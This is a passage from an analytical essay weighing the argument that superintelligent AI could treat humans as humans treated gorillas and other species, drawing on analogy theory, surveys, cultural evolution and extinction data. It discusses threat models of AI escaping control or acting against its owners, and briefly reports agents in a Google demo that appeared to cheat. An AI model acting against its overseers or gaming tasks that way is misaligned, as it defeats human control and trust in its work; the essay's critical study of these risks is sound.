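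A machine slightly brighter than the brightest person might not rule over humanity, since clever people do not rule over everyone else. Vinge had a much bigger gap in mind. Animals can adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations at far higher speeds to make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. If he is right, the third premise holds comfortably, but this is a claim about future machines, and the comparison with gorillas does not support it.

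People argue most about the fourth premise. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between two AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says that one important crux was how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs far exceeded them in number and cognitive power, and how relevant it is that present AIs mostly seem "pretty nice".

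AI could come to treat humans as humans have treated other species in at least two ways. Soares expects it to happen through indifference, because machines will pursue other goals and people will be in the way. Rise for Animals adds that AI could imitate humans. Developers train it on human writing, much of which assumes that the more intelligent may use the less intelligent, and a machine could apply that assumption to its makers. Better treatment of animals might help if imitation is the danger, and the group recommends it partly for this reason. It would do little to protect people from an indifferent AI, because, as Soares said in another interview that the group cites, nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about humans at all.

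An argument with four premises is also weaker than it sounds, because all four must be true. If someone is 80% confident of each premise, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. That is less than even odds, but still alarming. The remaining 59% isn't the probability that AI is safe, since AI could harm people for reasons unrelated to the comparison.

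### Possibility, probability and mechanism

How well the comparison works depends partly on its purpose. Russell mostly uses it against people who think the danger is impossible or meaningless, and one clear case is enough for that. If a critic claims that a species cannot lose control of its future to a cleverer one, gorillas are a counterexample. Russell needs the case to be real and needs there to be no known barrier to a similar outcome with machines, but he does not need to know how often such things happen.

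Slate Star Codex's review of *Human Compatible* says that Russell argues for a much weaker proposition than Bostrom does, one that doesn't depend on sudden leaps in capability or swarms of tiny robots. Russell claims only that if technology keeps advancing, AIs will at some point be smarter than people, and that this may be worth worrying about. The reviewer thought you have to strain to find objections. That seems right, though partly because the claim is so modest. It doesn't show that AI will cause a disaster, since many possible disasters never happen.

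Soares goes much further. When a podcast host asked him whether there was a more than 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he said that this is how it looks to him (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). To get a number like that from the fate of other species, you would need a reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to estimate the probability of a new one. Those cases would have to resemble the new one in the ways that matter, include good outcomes as well as bad, and be reasonably independent of one another.

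The most serious problem is that the cases aren't independent, because rhinos, gorillas and chickens all met the same dominant species. Laplace's rule of succession is an old formula for estimating a probability when you start with no idea of the odds. If *s* out of *n* past cases turned out badly, it puts the probability that the next one will at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a hundred species count as separate cases, all of them bad, the rule gives 101/102, or about 99%. If they count as a single bad case, because humans dominated them all, it gives 2/3, compared with 1/2 for no cases at all.

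AI also belongs to other classes. It is a machine, for instance, and no machine has ever taken over from its makers. Russell says a version of this argument (no machine has killed millions of people, so none will) hardly merits refutation. He has good reason to, because no past machine was superintelligent. But anyone who dismisses the evidence from past machines because AI is a new kind of thing should be just as suspicious of the evidence from other species.

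On the podcast, Soares compared the situation to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen rather than appealing to a tally. He is sure of the result, but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate. The comparison shows how a person can predict an outcome without predicting the route to it. But the rules of chess make the players opponents, whereas people disagree about whether an AI's aims would conflict with human ones. On that question, Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, points to how developers build AI. He thinks everyone will most likely die if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with "anything remotely like the current techniques", a condition that has no counterpart in the history of gorillas.

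Hawking's anthill works best as an illustration. The drowned ants make it easy to see how one creature can die as a side effect of another's project, whereas many people assume that a machine would have to hate them to kill them. An illustration like this needs a real mechanism and a clear example, and it works even if ants differ from people in many ways. But the anthill is not evidence that AI will resemble the dam builder. Somebody would have to establish that separately, from what is known about the goals of AI systems and the resources they would need. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Soares similarly used the evolution of primates to give an intuition about the timing of AI progress, which he called hard to predict.

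### When an analogy supports its conclusion

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), set out an analogy in two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the new case. Some features match across the columns, some differ, and some are unchecked. The prediction is about one of the unchecked features. Besides matches, Hesse required that the matching features be causally connected to the predicted one in the familiar case, and that the known differences not include anything essential to that connection.

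Paul Bartha developed similar tests in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). In the familiar case, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the predicted one, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. In one of his examples, a researcher noticed in 1934 that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects. It did, and it became the painkiller Demerol. Both effects plausibly came from the same action on the body. By contrast, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might well have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth in circling the sun, getting their light from it and, in some cases, having moons. Reid had little idea which of these features, if any, makes a planet habitable.

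For gorillas and AI the columns look roughly like this:

| | Gorillas and humans | Humans and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the greater abilities | Humans | AI, if people build superintelligence |
| What the stronger party wants | Farmland, timber, minerals, meat | Perhaps energy, land and materials, depending on its goals |
| How much it cares about the weaker party | A little, and more in recent decades | Unknown |
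| What the weaker party can do about it | Almost nothing | A good deal at first, since people run the power stations and chip factories |
| Who shaped the stronger party's wants | Natural selection and human culture | People, through training, with imperfect control |
| Result | Humans control the gorillas' future, and most gorilla populations have shrunk | To be predicted |

In the gorilla column, the outcome depends on several rows together. Superior abilities gave people guns, chainsaws and roads, but people also wanted what was in the forest and cared little about the gorillas, who could not stop them. The same abilities lead to a different result when people want something different, as with mountain gorillas. There are only about a thousand of them, but their number has been increasing because people protect them, even though the gap in ability is as wide in their case as in any other.

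Superior abilities therefore explain why the gorillas' future depends on humans, but not whether that future is good or bad. So the analogy gives fairly strong support to the prediction that humanity's future would come to depend on a superintelligence, as long as the machine's advantage is large enough to overcome human resistance. It gives much weaker support to Tegmark's and Hawking's prediction of death. The protected gorilla and the extinct rhinoceros differ mostly in how much people cared about them, and the table lists this factor as "unknown" for AI.

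Many of the differences between the columns don't weaken the analogy. AI runs on silicon, for example, but this has no obvious bearing on who controls whom. A more important difference is that people make AI, because this affects its goals. Campanella points out that humans would be creating their superiors deliberately, whereas the gorillas' ancestors did so by accident. Vinge thought that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon". This difference weakens the analogy only to the extent that people can choose a superintelligence's goals.

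Some differences also make the outlook worse for people than for gorillas. Gorillas and humans breathe the same air and need similar temperatures, so people who look after their own environment protect gorillas to some extent without trying. A machine does not need air or food. Soares talks about AI making the world uninhabitable, which humans could hardly do to gorillas without doing it to themselves.

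Bartha holds that an analogy that passes his tests makes its conclusion plausible enough to investigate, but not necessarily probable. By that standard, the comparison with gorillas is a good reason to investigate what AI systems would want and who could stop them, but it does little to answer either question.

### What happened when people read the argument

In 2024, AI Impacts tried to measure how persuasive the argument is by surveying about 570 members of the American public in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking.

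In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rise was about 1.3%. Estimates were high to begin with (the overall average was 24% and the median 11%), but participants who chose from buttons marked with ranges gave substantially lower answers than those who used a slider or typed a number.

The second species argument ranked somewhere in the middle. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand: AI gives some people the power to impose a future that others would find terrible, speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies, or makes events move too fast for anyone to control. Three arguments about dangerous new agents ranked below these: the second species argument, one about highly competent AIs whose goals conflict with human welfare, and one about people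 handing over most decisions to machines that are better at making them. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective. One reader suggested this was because it mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%, which was lower than the estimates many participants had already given.

This ranking deserves little weight. With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one. If the overall percentages applied to each argument, about nine of the 45 raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so a handful of people could move an argument several places. AI Impacts also included a control, which presented the possibility that AI might contribute substantially to music production as a reason to think it might threaten humanity. The control ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, and a control should rank low, but participants rated it the third most compelling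 argument.

In the first round, by contrast, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged, often while saying that the argument was fairly compelling. AI Impacts now thinks this was because that round listed counterarguments under each argument. It lists three for the second species argument. The first is that human dominance may come more from culture and stored knowledge than from individual intelligence. The second is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. The third is that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent.

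When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates went up overall. In the first round, 28 people changed their estimates, splitting 21 to 7. If they had been equally likely to move either way, a split that lopsided would happen only about once in eighty tries, so chance is a poor explanation. But the 40 participants read different arguments, and the published results do not show how counterarguments affected the second species argument in particular. Participants also saw objections without replies. A reader proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, to try to cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection, but admitted that this might flip the result again.

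## Whether intelligence is what gave humans power over other species

The first premise is that humans dominate other species because of their superior abilities, by which most people who use the argument mean intelligence. Human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes. Bigger brains make better plans, which bring more power, so a machine that planned better than people would have power over people. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky says many people would call intelligence "the Human Superpower", whatever they think about AI. He gives the example of someone from 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner and would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is of the same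 kind, but much larger.

The air conditioner is an awkward example for him, because the knowledge people inherited changed between 1517 and 2017, while their brains hardly did. Humans have had brains of roughly the present size for well over 100,000 years, but they were little threat to gorillas for most of that time. If individual intelligence were enough, humans should have gained power over other species much sooner.

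### Learning from other people

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) asked why people can live in so many more kinds of places than other land animals. They argued against an explanation associated with the psychologists Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker and the anthropologist John Tooby. On that view, other animals have minds suited to particular environments, while humans can reason about cause and effect and so improvise tools, traps and poisons wherever they are. Learning from one another makes this easier, but on this account people can live in so many places mainly because they can improvise.

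Boyd and colleagues accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at tasks such as planning and causal reasoning, but they deny that this explains human success. Nobody is clever enough to invent, in one lifetime, everything needed to survive in even one harsh habitat. People rely on knowledge that builds up over generations, often without understanding why it works.

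Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada. Women sewed five-layer winter footwear with fine bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread, which kept the water out. Hunters had no springy wood for long bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn and antler, and lashed a web of sinew along the back, which is under tension when the bow bends. A visitor would need all this and much more, including shelter.

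Sir John Franklin's expedition tested whether intelligence alone was enough to survive in the Arctic. In 1846 its two ships became trapped in the ice at King William Island, where the Netsilik, one of the Central Inuit peoples, had lived for almost a millennium. The Netsilik name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Franklin's men had an extensive library, three years of food and about two years to learn how to live there, and all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–1904, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and went on to complete the Northwest Passage.

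Henrich tells more of these stories in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, and Hanisch's *Lost explorers* adapts two of them for schools. In one, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian outback around 1860 and lived partly on nardoo, a fern that local people ate safely. They probably skipped preparation steps that make it less toxic, and they wasted away while eating large amounts of it.

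A stranded expedition can fail for several reasons, though. Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tins. They also numbered more than a hundred, in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups, so even expert seal hunters might have struggled to feed them all. Bayne's *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* describes a party nearby that made friends with the Inuit, learned from them and came home after four Arctic winters. That party was smaller, which may also have helped it survive.

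The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case, because the same people in the same place lost most of their power over caribou without becoming any less intelligent. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older members, who knew how to make kayaks, fish spears and bows, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had none of these tools. They could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. They remembered that such tools existed but couldn't work out how to make them. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, the group adopted them at once, and its population, which had been falling, began to grow.

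Intelligence still matters. A chimpanzee that spent two winters with the Netsilik would not learn to sew a parka. Boyd and colleagues conclude only that superior cognitive ability is not enough to explain human success, and their evidence supports that well.

### What young children do better than apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the cultural explanation in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees in two African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from reading or formal schooling. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have beaten the apes by a similar margin on every task, whereas a special gift for learning from one another should have put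 them ahead mainly on the social tasks.

Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities, and using a noise to locate something. Six were about other individuals, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
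|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social tasks, average | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone meant to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Following a reward as its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a reward from a noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |

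The children did better than both kinds of ape on five of the six social tasks. On the physical tasks they matched the chimpanzees overall but were far worse at using the stick.

Much of the social gap between the children and the chimpanzees comes from a single task, copying a demonstrated solution. This task was the only measure of social learning, which makes up a third of the social average, along with communication and understanding other minds. Without it, the children's lead falls from 38 points to 20, which is still large. The cultural explanation depends on copying, so the task is relevant, but each participant had only three trials, which is few for a task that affects the average so much.

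Herrmann and colleagues also noticed that the children beat the apes on three physical tasks that required judging causes before acting. This fits another possible explanation, that a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, might set humans apart. That ability would be closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

Age also matters, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. The experiment shows which human abilities develop early, but an adult would do much better on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues think adults owe most of that improvement to what they learn from others. Testing two-year-olds can't establish this, though the example of the Polar Inuit makes it plausible.

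### Elephants and beetles

One counterargument in the AI Impacts survey was that elephants have not dominated beetles despite being intelligent. People haven't done especially well against beetles either. Farmers have been fighting the Colorado potato beetle for more than 150 years, and it still damages their crops.

This is a good objection to the idea that every increase in intelligence brings more power, but a weaker one to the idea that intelligence brings great power only past a threshold. An elephant can learn from its mother where the water is, but elephants do not improve on their grandparents' tools, so each generation starts in much the same place. Humans passed the point at which each generation can build on the last one's improvements. Below that point, extra intelligence may bring only somewhat better foraging. An elephant would also gain little from ruling beetles.

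The beetles' success also should not reassure anybody about AI. The potato beetle survives because it is small and numerous, and breeds fast enough to evolve resistance to one insecticide after another. People are large, breed slowly, and live in places that are easy to find. In these respects they are much more like elephants, which people with guns killed without much difficulty.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

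François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argues in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says that human intelligence is mostly outside the brain, in civilisation, and that people's environment is what currently holds them back. He concludes that a better brain would achieve little by itself. Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of this argument in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet's evidence includes feral children, who grow up without human culture and never acquire language. He also asks whether a human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would survive for more than a few days.

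Chollet went further and said there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky's answer is that nobody faces all possible problems. Most possible worlds are patternless noise, and the actual one is not. He uses coins to show what "more general" can then mean:

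- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for one particular coin and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and also learns the bias of any other coin.
- A person can do something that Laplace's rule cannot, which is to notice that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, and then predict every toss.

Each method works in more worlds than the one before it. Yudkowsky says humans are more general than octopuses in the same sense, which is why people have walked on the Moon. This seems to answer the argument from the theorem, but Chollet's point about surroundings does not depend on that argument.

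Yudkowsky answers the argument about surroundings with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Human masters learn from a vast store of old games and from stronger players, and even the most talented person would lose to an ordinary professional if they had to reinvent the game alone. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. Yudkowsky adds that human civilisation was self-taught too, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

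So a machine can sometimes do without the inheritance that people depend on. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are known and a computer can easily play millions of games against itself. Nobody can learn to treat a new disease that way without a simulation that behaves like the disease. Where there isn't one, even a very capable AI has to wait for experiments, and Chollet is right that its surroundings will limit it. But they are unlikely to limit it to the human level, because an AI that people train on their writing and connect to laboratories has resources that a feral child lacks.

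### Technology that people would have too

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a similar view of human power to argue that people need not lose out. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* places AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet, according to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they say human intelligence is special because people have mastered their tools, not because of human biology. Since AI is one of those tools, they argue, better AI will often make people more capable too, and the useful comparison is between AI and people who are using AI. Gorillas, by contrast, did not gain the use of rifles and other human tools when humans did.

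Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction that can test this. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that human brains evolved on the savannah, where nothing rewarded accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant the unaided brain. They think that once a good team has the data and the training, massive computation can add little to its forecasts. They agree that AI is far ahead of people at chess, which they consider a different kind of task.

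They also think that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. People have to turn a capability into a product, learn to use it, and change organisations and laws to fit. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the delay has obvious drawbacks.

This is a good reason to expect AI to change the economy slowly, but it is less reassuring about a loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They meant human attackers, but the same would be true of an AI that acted against its owners.

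The argument also depends on AI remaining a tool. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also calls AI a tool, but he says in *Import AI 458* (2026) that continued success makes it more likely that "this tool itself becomes independent". It might soon be able to develop its own successor, which no car or power station could do. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that developers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself in this way, and they think outside bottlenecks would keep it from leading to superintelligence even if developers built it.

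Even an obedient AI could leave people with little to contribute. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. If they did, a person and an AI together would not be much more capable than the AI alone. Similarly, in chess, a strong player with a computer could for some years beat a computer alone, but today's programs gain almost nothing from a human partner. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is reassuring only while people add something, or can at least take the decisions back.

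### Copies and teams

Even if human power comes from the culture of whole societies, there may still be reason to fear AI, because AI systems are in some ways better suited to accumulating knowledge than people are. A person takes about twenty years to train, and most of what they know dies with them, as the Polar Inuit found. A company can copy a trained AI in minutes, skills included, keep a back-up, and run thousands of copies at once. Developers also train these systems on a large part of all human writing, so AI does not have to spend 100,000 years catching up. Although AI is usually pictured as a single brilliant machine, Yudkowsky thinks it makes little practical difference whether there is one agent or a hundred, as long as they pursue a goal coherently when seen from outside.

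That last condition is hard to meet. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may be no better than one at noticing a mistake. What one copy learns on the job also does not reach the others unless it is put into notes that they read or into further training.

In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had worked together to build a whole computer operating system from a single prompt. The work cost $916.92, and the agents had a budget of 2.6 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading day and night would need about fifteen years to read that much text, although much of it was probably the same material read repeatedly.

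Kapoor and Narayanan went through the announcement with three colleagues and found that it left out a good deal. The single prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not report how many attempts it took to write. People had designed the team's structure in advance, with specialised roles, a system for restarting agents that got stuck, and an agent that checked for cheating, because agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run. Simple operating systems are a common student project and many are freely available, but Google did not report checking whether the agents had copied one. It also did not release the prompt, the code or the logs.

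So the demonstration doesn't establish that agents can organise themselves to create something new. Kapoor and Narayanan still count it as part of "mounting evidence" that teams of agents can work on some tasks for very long periods, with little or no human help, and without getting stuck or confused. This is a significant concession, because they are two of the best-known sceptics about superintelligence. This ability matters for the comparison with other species because no other animal can take over a long joint project from humans.

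Skills in AI research can also be copied. The successor-building system that Clark considers possible could therefore be many AIs, each able to do the work of a good researcher. Their owner could run as many as the available computers allowed, and they could give the next generation everything they had learned. This would speed up research a great deal where ideas and labour are scarce, but much less where progress is limited by the supply of chips or by experiments that take a long time however many researchers there are.

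### The abilities that produce power

The safest way to repair the first premise is to replace "intelligence" with "the abilities that produce power". For humans, these include learning from others, storing knowledge and adding to it, cooperating in large numbers, and making tools that act on the physical world. They also include individual reasoning, which all the others depend on to some degree.

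In this form the premise is hard to deny, but it is also close to a truism, because it amounts to saying that humans became powerful through whatever made them powerful. It also makes the third premise, that AI will have a similar advantage, harder to establish. High scores on reasoning tests would not be enough, because AI systems would have to outdo people at the whole combination, and those people would have AI of their own. A brilliant but isolated machine might lack what it needs to survive, as Franklin's men did when they ran out of food despite having an excellent library.

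AI does better on some items on the list than on others. It already has an enormous stock of human knowledge and can pass on skills by copying software, which no animal can do. AI systems are getting better at working together, but people designed the team in Google's demonstration. AI is weakest at acting on the physical world, where it still depends on machinery that people run.

People can also remove that weakness themselves by giving AI control of the machinery because it runs the machinery better. Humans gained power over gorillas without the gorillas' help, but AI systems are starting inside human society, with access to its knowledge and institutions. People could give them many of the abilities that produce power because doing so is useful.

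## What humans have done to other species, in numbers

The second premise is that human dominance has been bad for other species. Humans probably wiped out most of the largest land animals, and now kill more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year. But they have driven only a small share of known species extinct, and some species are more numerous than ever.

### The largest land animals

Fifty thousand years ago, elephants or their relatives lived on every continent except Australia and Antarctica. South America had ground sloths as heavy as elephants, and Australia had relatives of the wombat as heavy as a rhinoceros. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more. Eleven are left: three species of elephant, four of rhinoceros, two of wild cattle, the common hippopotamus and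 the giraffe. Few species of small mammal, plant or sea creature went extinct in the same period.

Svenning and colleagues think people caused these extinctions, mainly through hunting. The climate changed sharply during the last ice age, but it had changed just as sharply in earlier ones without such losses. Elephants or their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they disappeared about 10,000 years ago. The dates also fit the spread of people better than any one change in climate. Most of Australia's large animals disappeared between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, those in the Americas from about 20,000 years ago, and New Zealand's giant birds only about 600 years ago. Losses were lightest in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had long lived alongside early humans and may have adapted to them.

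Hunting also explains why size mattered. Large animals breed slowly, so hunters can wipe them out without killing many at a time, and the decline can be too slow for any one hunter to notice. If hunters take slightly more animals than are born, so that a population of 10,000 shrinks by 1% a year, about 3,700 are left after a century and fewer than ten after 700 years.

Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. A population's past size affects how varied its genes are today, so researchers could reconstruct the past population sizes of 139 surviving species of large mammals. More than 90% declined steeply, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* links these declines to human expansion rather than climate.

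Many specialists are unconvinced that humans were the main cause of the megafauna extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, found that 82 named humans as the main cause, 82 named climate and 71 proposed a mixture. Most of the others named no main cause. The results varied considerably by field. Papers in ecology journals named humans about twice as often as climate, while papers in Quaternary science (the study of the last 2.6 million years) named climate about twice as often as humans. Most archaeology papers reached no firm conclusion.

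The number of papers on each side doesn't show which side is right. Global studies overwhelmingly attribute the extinctions to humans. They have an advantage over regional studies, because the climate changed so often that a study of one region can find a climatic shift close in time to almost any extinction. But global studies can also miss places where something else happened. According to *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar*, hunters had been on the island for about 3,000 years before the large animals of its wetter regions crashed, so the arrival of hunters can't have been enough to cause the crash. In Australia, nobody has found a site where people killed the large animals that went extinct. A cut on the shinbone of an extinct kangaroo once seemed to be a sign of butchery there, but *Australia’s First Peoples* concludes that people probably made the cut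 after the bone had dried out or fossilized.

In *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026) simulated about 2,000 mammal species. They found that harsh conditions at the height of the last ice age contributed to the extinction of mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths, but that the spread of people was crucial.

The evidence that humans played a decisive role in these extinctions seems strong overall, though it is thin for particular species. Even where the cold contributed, people made the difference if the animals had survived every earlier ice age and died out in the one when people arrived.

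### Moravec's marsupials

Moravec's own example of a stronger species eliminating a weaker one involved placental mammals and marsupials, not humans. In the passage that Joy made famous, South America was once full of marsupials, including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. Within a few thousand years after the isthmus of Panama rose, slightly superior placental mammals from the north had eliminated nearly all of them.

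Palaeontologists now give a different account. South America's native hoofed animals, sloths and armadillos were placental mammals, not marsupials. The continent did have large pouched predators, the sparassodonts, which were close relatives of marsupials. The most famous, the sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus*, disappeared about three million years ago, well before sabre-toothed cats arrived from the north. Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2013) compared the fossil dates of sparassodonts and their supposed rivals, and found that the sparassodonts had declined before most of those rivals arrived. Marsupials also still do well in the region. More than a hundred species of opossum live in the Americas, and one has spread north as far as Canada.

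Moravec was partly right. Carrillo and colleagues (2020) found that southern mammals died out at a higher rate than northern ones during the exchange, which is a large part of why northern lineages did so much better. Nobody has established why their rate was higher, though northern predators may have contributed. But many southern mammals survived. Ground sloths, armoured glyptodonts and the last native hoofed mammals lived alongside the newcomers for more than two million years, and disappeared only around the time people arrived.

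Some of the northern winners died out then too. *Smilodon*, the sabre-toothed cat that had come south, was still hunting large prey in Argentina when people lived nearby. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* attributes its extinction mainly to a changing climate and the collapse of its food supply, and finds no evidence that people targeted it. Most of South America's giants survived for a very long time alongside their northern competitors, so Moravec's example is weak evidence for his rule that species almost never survive a superior competitor.

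### Other human species

About 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with at least four other kinds of human: Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans further east, and two small species on the islands of Flores and Luzon. All have since died out, and the Neanderthals were gone by about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe.

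The disappearance of other human species is the case closest to our own and one of the hardest to interpret. There is little direct evidence that our species killed them. One Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq has a rib wound that a thrown spear may have caused, but a single wound is not evidence of widespread violence. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups and were often inbred, so they may have been vulnerable to bad luck, a harsh climate or slightly more successful neighbours. Archaeologists know even less about what happened to the human species on Flores and Luzon.

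Neanderthals and Denisovans also had children with modern humans. People whose ancestors come from outside Africa typically get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some people in New Guinea and the Philippines get a few per cent from Denisovans. Whether these groups went extinct is partly a matter of definition, but a 2% share is not much of a survival. The hope that humans will merge with AI raises a similar question about how large the human share would be.

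### Extinctions since 1500

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the official list of extinct species. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) used a version in which 989 species had died out since 1500, or 0.6% of the about 163,000 species the IUCN had assessed.

Wiens and Saban mainly counted genera, which are groups of closely related species. They were responding to the ecologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, who argued in 2023 that genera of land vertebrates were disappearing at a rapidly accelerating rate, as part of a sixth mass extinction. Wiens and Saban found that 102 genera had been lost, less than 0.5% of those assessed. More than half were birds or mammals, and 76% had lived only on islands. The rate of loss was highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and has fallen since.

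A second paper by the pair reached a similar result for species. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) reports that extinction rates among land vertebrates, plants and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) have fallen over the last hundred years. Most species that went extinct in the past lived on islands, and they often died out because people brought in rats, pigs or goats. Most threatened species today live on the mainland and are losing their habitat. Wiens and Saban therefore warn against using past extinctions to predict future ones.

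Recent extinctions may be undercounted, because biologists often wait decades before they declare a species extinct in case somebody still finds one. When Wiens and Saban added 37 genera that the IUCN lists as possibly extinct, the worst decades stayed the same, but some decades between the 1960s and the 2000s also had fairly high numbers of extinctions. The early twentieth-century peak seems real, but the fall since then may be less steep than it looks.

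Ceballos told Science News, in *A sixth mass extinction?*, that the disagreement is mostly about semantics. He and Ehrlich think shrinking populations matter more than whether a species' last member is still alive. They have a good point, because the IUCN's list counts a species with fifty members left as a survivor. A low extinction count can therefore go with enormous population losses, though this doesn't show that extinctions are accelerating.

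Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine object that Wiens and Saban, in an earlier article, divided known extinctions by the number of all identified species, most of which nobody has checked. Among molluscs, about 300 of the 6,000 or so species that experts have evaluated are extinct, or 5%. In *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (2022), Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine had extrapolated from land snails to estimate that 7.5% to 13% of all known species may already be extinct. That extrapolation is bold because land snails often live on a single island or hillside and most insects do not. But the low figure for insects is uncertain too, because the IUCN has assessed species in only about 3% of arthropod genera.

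Neither side thinks other species are safe. Wiens told Science News that climate change could still destroy 30% or 40% of all species in the next hundred years. *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, by Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, compares extinctions since about 130,000 years ago with the fossil record. It concludes that human-caused extinctions fall far short of those from the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which killed an estimated 76% of species, but have probably surpassed most other extinction events since then.

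### Farms and wild animals

In 2023, a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel estimated that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, compared with about 390 million for people and 630 million for their livestock. People and livestock together therefore outweigh wild land mammals by about fifty to one.

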